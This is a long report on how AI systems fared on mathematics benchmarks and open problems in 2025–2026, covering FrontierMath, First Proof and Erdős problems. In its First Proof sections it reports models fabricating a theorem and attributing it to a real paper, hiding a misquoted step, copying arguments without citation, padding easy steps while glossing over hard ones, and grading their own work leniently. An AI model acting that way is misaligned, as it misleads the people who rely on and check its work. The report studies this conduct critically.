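The highest possible score on version 1 may have been above 58%, even though Epoch AI changed 42% of the problems, because a change need not affect the answer. If a problem contains a misprint that any reader would see through, or leaves out a condition that everyone would assume, a correct solver still gets the point. Removed problems may also have had faults other than a wrong answer. If "fatal" errors are those that cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, the flags on about a third of the problems suggest a limit of around 67%, or higher if some flags were mistaken. A model could even exceed that limit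 by making some of the same mistakes as the problem writers.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found that it had misstated one of FrontierMath's public sample problems. Several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as written. These models had followed the wording exactly, unlike those that answered altered puzzles with the famous solutions to the originals.

Two similar repairs that month allow a comparison of the same models' scores before and after a correction. Epoch AI's page for the old version records that its grading program had marked one Tier 4 problem incorrectly and that Epoch had misstated another. Epoch regraded the first and gave the corrected version of the second to every model that had scored over 10%. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort got both right, which added about four percentage points to each model's score on the 48-problem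 set. GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 got only the regraded problem right and gained about two points. All the models that gained were already among the strongest, as the formula would predict.

Technical faults can also look like failures in mathematics. Grok 4, from xAI, scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but network errors and timeouts had interrupted 8 of its 48 attempts, and Epoch AI's procedure generally counted these as wrong. Gemini 3 Pro lost three problems to similar errors when it scored 19%. Solving all three would have raised its score only to 25%.

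### Graders that make mistakes

Many tests, unlike FrontierMath, allow answers in any form and have a language model decide whether each one matches the official answer, which adds another source of error. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined this error in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, using Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems.

They first cleaned up the problems, editing about 15% of them. One was to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure wasn't included. The automatic judge marked GPT-5's request for the missing figure wrong because the official answer was 23. Another problem was to find the smallest positive integer that didn't appear in any question at a particular contest in 2023. Nobody could answer that without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the correct number, perhaps because the papers were in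 its training data.

The team excluded the problems that could not be graded this way and had two language models, GPT-5 mini and the collection's original judge, Omni-Judge, assess the answers to the remaining 4,181. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, or about 8%. Mathematicians checked 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 involved a faulty problem or official answer. Excluding those, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases.

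Most of Omni-Judge's mistakes came from not recognizing that two expressions were equal. For one problem, the official answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n. GPT-5 had simplified this further to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number. The two are always equal. For n = 3, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and 3 × 4/3 is also 4. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because the official one involved no rounding.

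A better judge can still grade incorrectly if it trusts an official answer that is wrong. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The official answer listed only four pairs, such as (2, 1) and (3, 1), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 gave a general description that covers all the pairs. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it had been instructed to treat the official answer as correct, while the weaker Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's answer.

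The choice of judge affected some models more than others. GPT-5's total hardly changed, because grading mistakes in its favor and against it nearly canceled out. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 12 points lower on the hardest problems with Omni-Judge than with GPT-5 mini, and it took first place overall only when GPT-5 mini was the judge. Omni-Judge's ranking therefore partly reflected how easily it could read each model's answers, not just the models' mathematical ability.

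Adamczewski and Bloom mention that in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems from a separate collection of open problems because their checking programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

### Scores on the corrected benchmark

Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly before and after the audit. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's first results for those two models on version 2, and 量子位 reports later results.

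| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 1 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1 | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | about 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 88–90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 98% |

The corrections explain only part of the increase. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems in version 1. Even if all 19 of the problems Epoch AI later corrected or removed were in this set, and none of them could have earned GPT-5.2 Pro a point, it would have solved 15 of 29 sound problems, or about half. That is the highest its score on the sound problems could have been, and it is still far below the scores of the later models.

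Differences in how people ran the tests are also small by comparison. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because its usual harness kept timing out. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, one on the website and one in the harness, but only four of the problems were the same. Counting every problem solved in either run raised its score from 13% to 17%. The two figures for Claude Fable 5 differ by one problem out of 41.

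OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as having saturated Tier 4, meaning that the test is now too easy to measure further improvement. Astra missed one problem but solved the only one that no model had solved before, so by September 2026 AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. Epoch AI had once written that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

These results are good evidence that the corrected answers are mostly right, since models have now matched all of them. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

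Astra did far worse when it had to prove its results. Adamczewski and Bloom gave it 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each, and accepted only a complete formal proof or disproof. It solved two, or 3%, and the four other models they tested solved none. The test is harder than Tier 4 because no one knew the answers and the model had to write every step in Lean. The score therefore doesn't separate the difficulty of finding a proof from the difficulty of formalizing it.

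## First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems

A proof is harder to grade than a final answer like those FrontierMath requires, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have almost nothing in common. A reader therefore has to check every step of each proof. A computer can do this only for formal proofs, and mathematicians write very few of their proofs formally.

In spring 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT had experts grade full proofs that reasoning models wrote for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the models earned less than 5% of the points, including o3-mini, which had done well on FrontierMath's final answers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 25%.

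In July, however, an unreleased OpenAI model earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. A Google system also reached gold. The two contests aren't directly comparable, since the problems, graders and models all differed. But they show that a model's trouble with proofs in March didn't predict how the next one would do in July.

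Graders also have to decide how much detail a proof needs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes two grading policies that differ on this, so a proof that fails under the first can pass under the second. Under the first, which follows olympiad standards, leaving out a nontrivial argument is a substantial error even if the final answer is right. Under the second, meant for expert-level mathematics, the same gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails.

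### An open experiment in February 2026

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have not yet published. Eleven mathematicians started the series, and *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains the first ten problems. Each came up in the research of a team member, who had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, smaller steps toward the main result of a longer paper. No solution had appeared online or in a talk, so a model could not succeed by finding one.

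The team posted its own solutions in encrypted form and released the key on February 13. Until then, anyone could try the problems with any system and any amount of help. The mathematicians had tested public models from Google and OpenAI on about 20 candidate problems, giving each model one attempt and no follow-up. The models struggled with many of the final ten, though the team expected that follow-up prompts would have produced better answers.

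Howlett (2026) later noted in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the AI companies did much better with internal models than their public ones had done. The way the models were used also differed. OpenAI had its internal model exchange drafts with ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts to submit. OpenAI admitted that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, an outside team, reported in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that they had solved two problems, subject to an audit, and likewise warned that "one prompt isn't enough".

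Nobody can say exactly how many problems the AI systems solved in February. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences puts the combined total at six or more. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt thought perhaps eight were solved, among many wrong proofs. There were no official graders, and some solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also often unclear how much a mathematician had guided the AI.

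### A controlled test in June

The organizers ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new problems whose human proofs were up to eight pages long. They accepted only publicly available models, or harnesses that called such models, which excluded the internal models that had done so well in February. Each system received the problems as text and had 24 hours to return its solutions without human input.

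About 30 specialists refereed the solutions, much as they would for a journal. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees. The organizers used the referees' reports to rate each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

A solution could pass with a minor mathematical error. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Referees could not rate a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for bad writing or missing citations.

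The table gives the verdicts and how long the problems' authors said the work had taken people, or should take them. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and Momus from Princeton.

| Problem | Human time | ProofCouncil | UCLA harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | several days | minor | minor | minor | reject |
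| 2. Möbius bands | about 4 years, off and on, for a similar theorem | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 3. Weighted sums | not given | minor | reject | reject | reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | about 2 weeks, part-time | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| 5. Random heat equation | 4–5 weeks | flawless | reject | reject | reject |
| 6. Lattices | 4–5 months | no solution | flawless | flawless | reject |
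| 7. Matchings | a few hours | flawless | minor | flawless | minor |
| 8. Matroids | not given | reject | major | reject | reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | not given | minor | minor | minor | reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | 2–3 weeks (estimate) | major | reject | major | reject |
| **Passes** | | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| **Cost** | | $3,186 | $4,799 | $117 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether an AI system would solve it. ChatGPT solved the lattice problem, which came out of four to five months of serious effort by two mathematicians, for $11. No system made substantial progress on the geometry problem, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks at a third of his working time. The lattice comparison somewhat overstates ChatGPT's advantage, because the two mathematicians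 were working on a larger conjecture and had to find out what to prove, while ChatGPT received the finished statement.

The test gives no human score to compare with the systems' results, although Nature concluded that they had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. People had solved all ten problems because the test only included problems with a human proof, and each author was a specialist working on a question they had chosen. Few if any mathematicians could have solved problems from all ten fields in a day.

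### What a harness added

The June results measure elicitation more directly than usual, because ProofCouncil mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organizers also tested alone with a single prompt. ProofCouncil also consulted weaker models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

ProofCouncil passed on six problems and ChatGPT on five, but technical trouble with problem 6 affected both totals. ProofCouncil returned nothing because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. ChatGPT's solution came from a separate retry, without which the totals would be six and four. With a retry of its own, ProofCouncil would probably have solved the problem too, as Abouzaid and colleagues suggest, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on the other nine. That would make the totals seven and five. Under either adjustment, the harness added two solved problems, numbers 3 and 5.

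ProofCouncil's runs cost about $1,025 for the two problems that only it solved, compared with $215 for the four that both systems solved. Another $1,945 or so went to the three that neither solved. Overall, ProofCouncil cost about 27 times as much as ChatGPT.

Spending more did not reliably help. The UCLA harness used the same base model and cost 50% more than ProofCouncil, but it solved the same five problems as ChatGPT alone. So how a harness uses its budget matters more than how big the budget is, though a single run of each system can't show which features of ProofCouncil explain its better result.

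It can't firmly show a difference, either. Only two problems separated ProofCouncil from ChatGPT, and if the two systems were equally good, ProofCouncil would do better on both one time in four. In the October batch, ProofCouncil again beat its main base model by two problems, which is some evidence that it did help.

Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro and passed only on the matching problem. At least four of its calls showed signs of a timeout or a similar fault, so its low score may partly reflect faulty software. Before the test, the people who wrote the problems had tried all ten on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 30 minutes, and no model had solved any of them. Gemini therefore failed the matching problem in that setup but solved it as part of Momus a month later. Momus may have helped, or Gemini may have been luckier the second time.

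### What the referees found

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem asks whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. The human authors had proved that it can't. ProofCouncil proved this with a different argument and obtained a stronger result in the process. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

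ChatGPT got stuck at the same place, but its solution did not mention this. The solution correctly identified the key step, then justified it with a misquoted theorem. The theorem guarantees a property almost everywhere, which allows for negligible exceptions, but ChatGPT used it as though the property held everywhere. The referees noted that a reader from outside the field would have trouble finding this error.

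ProofCouncil passed problem 3 without fully answering the question. In the problem, some weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. The question is which values of p guarantee, for any choice of weights, that the included weights total at least p with probability at least p. The value p = 40% fails. With three equal weights, the total reaches 40% only if at least two are included, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%.

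ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that the claim holds for p = 1/k, for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, which appears to be new. The human authors had proved the claim for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, using a link to a known conjecture that ProofCouncil missed. They suspect that it holds for every p up to 1/3, but think that proving this could be as hard as proving the conjecture. Neither the human authors nor ProofCouncil solved the whole problem, so a pass meant correct and original progress.

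The systems did best where the literature already contained a similar argument. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had spent about four years on a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip a half twist and joining its ends. His problem for First Proof changed the setting so that nobody could just quote his theorem. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Schwartz had predicted beforehand that a system might do this, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

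Two of the three solutions did not cite his paper, although they copied its terminology and even its labels for parts of a diagram. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would have treated this as plagiarism if a person had submitted it. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in eight of ChatGPT's ten solutions. That count doesn't include its attempt at the geometry problem. There, it invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the result in a few lines.

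Many of the failed solutions covered routine steps in great detail and gave little to the hard one. The mathematicians who posed the matroid problem had predicted this fairly well, giving an advanced system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction but only a 40–50% chance of verifying that it worked. ChatGPT wrote pages on the easy material, then covered the verification in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. ProofCouncil cited the crucial fact as known, but it was not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, but spent a long time on it without finding a complete proof.

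This habit makes AI proofs slow to grade. The correct pages make the proof look careful, and a reader who checks only a few steps will probably pick sound ones. Yang Hui He described the same problem when he complained in Berkeley about "proof by intimidation."

Language models could referee more cheaply, but they cannot yet replace the experts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later UCLA harness called Ansatz and reports that it passed all ten June problems, including the geometry problem, although its pass on the weighted sums problem was partial. But models did the grading, and some searches continued after their first time limit.

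The same study shows that a model can be lenient with its own work. In one version of the harness, the agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them and rejected 3 of 831. A separate reviewer, also a language model, then checked 206 of the accepted arguments and rejected 20. The sample was not random, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 10%.

### October: wrong answers cost points

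The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and changed the scoring. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) says that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, according to Jiang and colleagues. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a system could decline to answer and receive zero.

The negative scores were meant to discourage bluffing. For example, if a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system with probability p of being right has an expected score of 2p − 1 for submitting, so it should submit only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In June, by contrast, a system lost nothing by submitting a proof it had reason to doubt.

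| System | Main model or models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Only Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined any problems. It submitted five solutions, of which three were correct, while Astra submitted ten and got seven right. Declining problems therefore didn't make Siege's submissions more reliable than Astra's, though five is a very small sample. The headline count also doesn't reflect the benefit of declining, because a refusal and a confident wrong proof both count as failures.

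ProofCouncil again did better than its main base model and again cost much more, $1,888 against $36. But MerLean, which was also built on GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt. ProofCouncil's harness seems to have raised the model's score, and MerLean's seems to have lowered it. Systems with largely the same underlying model produced between four and nine correct solutions, which is a strong reason not to treat any one of these scores as a measure of the model's ability.

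The warning also applies to Humanize. Its model, Kimi K3, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. First Proof (2026) concluded from Humanize's score of zero that open-weight systems trail the best closed ones by much more than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks. Reviewers found major errors in every solution and judged the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That is good evidence of a wide gap, but the organizers tested Kimi K3 only inside this one harness, so they can't tell how much of the failure was due to the model rather than the harness.

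At least one of the five systems solved each problem, leaving aside the quality of the writing and citations, which had improved less. Referees found the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, and gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions a negative average score for exposition.

### Why the three batches do not form a trend

The number of problems that at least one system solved was six or more in February, seven in June and ten in October, but the tests changed too much between batches for these numbers to measure progress.

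| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems | anything, including internal models | four, public models only | five, public models only |
| Human help | possible, unverified | none | none |
| Who ran the systems | participants | organizers | organizers |
| Grading | informal discussion | 2–3 referees per solution | 2–3 referees per solution, negative scores possible |

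Comparing the February and June results probably understates how much AI improved, because February's total combined everyone's best efforts, with unreleased models and possible human help, while June's came from four public systems working alone. Comparing June with October is fairer, since the organizers ran both tests under similar rules. By First Proof's count, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, and both cost less.

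Ten problems are still too few to show how much better the systems became. A system that never improved and had a 70% chance of solving each problem would score from five to nine in about 92% of batches. Both gains fall within that range, so chance alone could have produced them, although the falling costs and longer proofs suggest at least some of the improvement is real.

Screening makes the comparison harder still. The June organizers kept only problems that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had failed. In February they had also tried the problems on models, but did not require that the models fail. They had planned a process similar to June's for October, but in their outline they mention only a round of refereeing.

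Screening can lower models' scores and make the progress between them look larger. Suppose an older model solves ten of 20 problems, and a newer one solves the same ten and four more, so the scores are 50% and 70%. If the ten that the older model solved are removed, it scores 0% on the rest and the newer one scores 40%. The apparent progress has doubled, from 20 points to 40.

Chance weakens the effect. If the older model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, rather than always solving the same half, one round of screening removes about ten problems that it happened to solve. It would still solve about half of the rest on a second try. A model that has failed a problem once may therefore still be able to solve it, as Gemini's success on the matching problem illustrates.

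The distortion in June was probably modest. Gilbert, a mathematician who helped develop the batch, writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate problems. The organizers discarded only two after the trials on models, both because a model had found a published result that made the problem easy. If both had stayed in and every system had solved them, ChatGPT's score would have risen from 50% to 58% and ProofCouncil's from 60% to 67%. Choices made before the trials may have mattered more, since the organizers had asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, and authors would naturally avoid ones they expected a model to solve.

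The way First Proof selects problems also makes them easier in one respect. It includes only problems that someone has already solved in a few pages, so each is certain to have a short proof or counterexample, whereas an open problem may have neither. This is probably one reason GPT-6 Astra did much better on First Proof than on Adamczewski and Bloom's open Erdős problems. Another difference is that the Erdős problems required proofs in Lean.

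## Open problems attempted in bulk

Open problems, unlike those in First Proof, may have no short solution. But there are thousands of them, and a company can run a model on them all and announce only the ones the model solves. How much such an announcement means depends on how many problems the model attempted and how those problems got onto the list.

The problems of Paul Erdős are the best-documented example. Erdős posed them in many papers and other sources, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a public website. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked open.

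### Ten solutions that already existed

That same month Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

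The confusion came from the word "open". Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that on Bloom's site it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. A problem can be listed as open even if nobody has tried to solve it. GPT-5's searches were useful to the site, and also turned up partial results on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of another. But the searches showed that GPT-5 was good at finding proofs in the literature, which is a different skill from inventing them.

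A label that records only what people have found in the literature covers very different problems. Some Erdős problems are famous, with prizes and decades of papers, while others are questions Erdős asked once and mathematicians then forgot. Bloom has criticized using his whole list as a test of AI because the problems vary so much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have already put into them.

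In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated the proofs into Lean. Not all of the proofs were new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof was correct, and Lean checks only correctness, so it couldn't have detected this.

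Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognized as solved by AI on its own, with no earlier solution found. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how much checking this took. The problem's vague wording left it unclear what Erdős had meant. Some people thought the proof relied on a human's observation, until Terence Tao vouched that it didn't. KoishiChan, a contributor who had often found older solutions to problems that AI was supposed to have solved, looked for one here and found nothing. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor, however, and says it was solved with known methods.

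### From 700 problems to five new solutions

Google DeepMind published the failures along with the successes. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's site marked as open. Aletheia is a system built on the Gemini model that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. It filtered its own answers by checking them, and human experts graded those that remained.

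| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate solutions | 212 | 30% |
| Candidates that the experts could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct, and answering the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

Anyone reporting this experiment could honestly give a success rate of 9%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on what "success" means.

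Plain error was the most common problem among the 200 graded answers. Experts found that 137 were wrong, although all of them had passed the system's own checks. The automatic checker therefore let through about two wrong proofs for every correct one.

Another 50 answers were correct proofs, but of statements Erdős hadn't intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal-proof blog, gives a simple example of how this can happen. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. If someone writes the theorem down and forgets to exclude zero, then a = b = c = 0 is a valid one-line refutation of what they wrote, but not of Fermat's theorem.

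That left 13 problems, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. The 13 therefore include both proofs and solutions found in the literature, so 13 out of 700 isn't the rate at which Aletheia proved open problems. Feng and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without anyone realizing it has a source.

Counts of new solutions tend to shrink after publication, because people find older papers that already contain some of the solutions. In a revised version, Feng and colleagues reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery, which lowered their count to five. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, from November, credits the study with four. The team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

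Requiring formal proofs gets rid of the 137 wrong answers but not the 50 misreadings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an experiment by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran a proof-writing agent on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then put into Lean. The nine statements it settled belonged to seven problems, some only as parts or variants, and the agent unambiguously resolved just four. Problem 741 asks about the "density" of a set of numbers, which can mean at least three things. The agent disproved the statement on one reading and proved it on another, and a third is still open.

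### The results that mathematicians cared about

Bloom wrote in September 2026 that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI had been forgotten until his website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He made an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, each of which was famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers. He called their solution a watershed for AI in mathematical research.

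Number 90, the unit distance problem, is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid can have more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is at most n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. If so, the maximum exceeds n by at most a very slowly growing factor. For decades most experts believed that no arrangement could do much better than a grid.

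In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved them wrong. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, for some fixed δ > 0. The original proof didn't give a value for δ, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture, because o(1) eventually falls below it.

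Mathematicians reacted very differently than they had in October. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, called the solution "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", as *an openai model solved famous math* (2026) reports. Bloom thought that the model had succeeded by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed", in a comment reproduced in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*. If he is right, the problem was hard for people partly because the approach that worked looked unpromising. A model that can spend time on unpromising approaches has an advantage on such problems, but may have none on others that are just as famous.

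On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of Astra, each with a complete proof in Lean. No one had made progress on the main question in any of the ten problems for at least a decade. One problem was whether every group is sofic, which had been open since 1999, when Mikhail Gromov introduced what are now called sofic groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and they call a group sofic if shuffles of a large enough deck of cards can imitate any finite part of it almost perfectly. Every group anyone had examined was sofic, but Astra constructed one that isn't. It also settled three Erdős problems, including number 183, which concerns how large a network can be before every coloring of its links with a fixed number of colors contains a triangle in a single color. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloom called the ten results "big news" and rated them above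 the unit distance result, which he had helped to verify.

Some mathematicians were unhappy with the papers themselves. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes one of them, Fournier-Facio, who wanted OpenAI held to "the same academic standards that we are". The company said it would make small updates.

OpenAI didn't say how many problems Astra had failed to solve, as Willison (2026) pointed out on the day. A month later, a Mathstodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that the team had tried about 500, for a success rate of 2%. The number of failures doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true, but it does affect how much each one cost. According to Willison, OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each solution, though SiliconANGLE gives roughly $2,000 for all ten. If the rumor is right and failed attempts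 cost about as much as successful ones, the real cost per solution was about 50 times the reported figure.

Collecting announcements from many companies doesn't solve this problem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey, includes a long table of open problems that AI is said to have settled. It presents the table as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, explicitly not as a count of problems solved, and doesn't give the information needed to calculate a success rate.

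### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. The company also said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

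In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), Marcus still complained that "we know nothing about the failure rate". That is too strong, since 372 successes out of about 4,000 implies a failure rate of roughly 91%. His objection that OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure is better supported. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that produced them.

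The 9% also includes partial results. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the 4,000. They estimate that a typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly $100 to $1,000.

One of the most celebrated results, the model's proof about the Riemann zeta function, doesn't belong in this calculation because OpenAI says it did not come from the standard procedure. The proof therefore probably took far more than three hours of computing and isn't an example of what one prompt can do. It shows that the function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width inside the region where they might lie. The number theorist Frank Calegari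 called it "a very strong intermediate result".

On October 7, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. Together these are about 2% of the manuscripts, which is low, but four days isn't long to read hundreds of papers.

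The sign error also shows that some of the 722 manuscripts depend on others, so they can't all be counted as separate successes. For example, one proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This extends a famous 1970 result about whole-number solutions. The proof depends on two other results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

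About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. But having Lean code doesn't always mean that a computer has checked the main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, a result Xena considers impressive, but not the conjecture itself. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything.

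The same care is necessary with OpenAI's newest release, six papers posted on December 4 about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is the standard one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, and one is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, but readers have to check the written argument for that.

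The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results, but he thought this was the wrong test. He expected that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all of them could do new things with those ideas, some of them practical. Litt has argued that in his own research, finding the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. A model working through a list of 4,000 ready-made questions does not have to find the statements itself.

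### What a rate of 9% means

Where Lean has checked the main theorem, the October model's ability to solve the problem is beyond doubt. But the model made no reportable progress on about ten problems for each one where it did, so someone who picks one problem at random from OpenAI's list should expect the model to fail. Someone who picks ten at random has about a 62% chance of progress on at least one. This is why trying problems in bulk works so well for a company but is much less help to a mathematician who cares about one problem.

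For whatever reason, people had solved none of the 4,000 problems, so 9% should not be read like a poor grade on a school test, where somebody has already solved every question.

The rate also belongs to the list as much as to the model. Four attempts on open problems gave these results:

| Attempt | Problems tried | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
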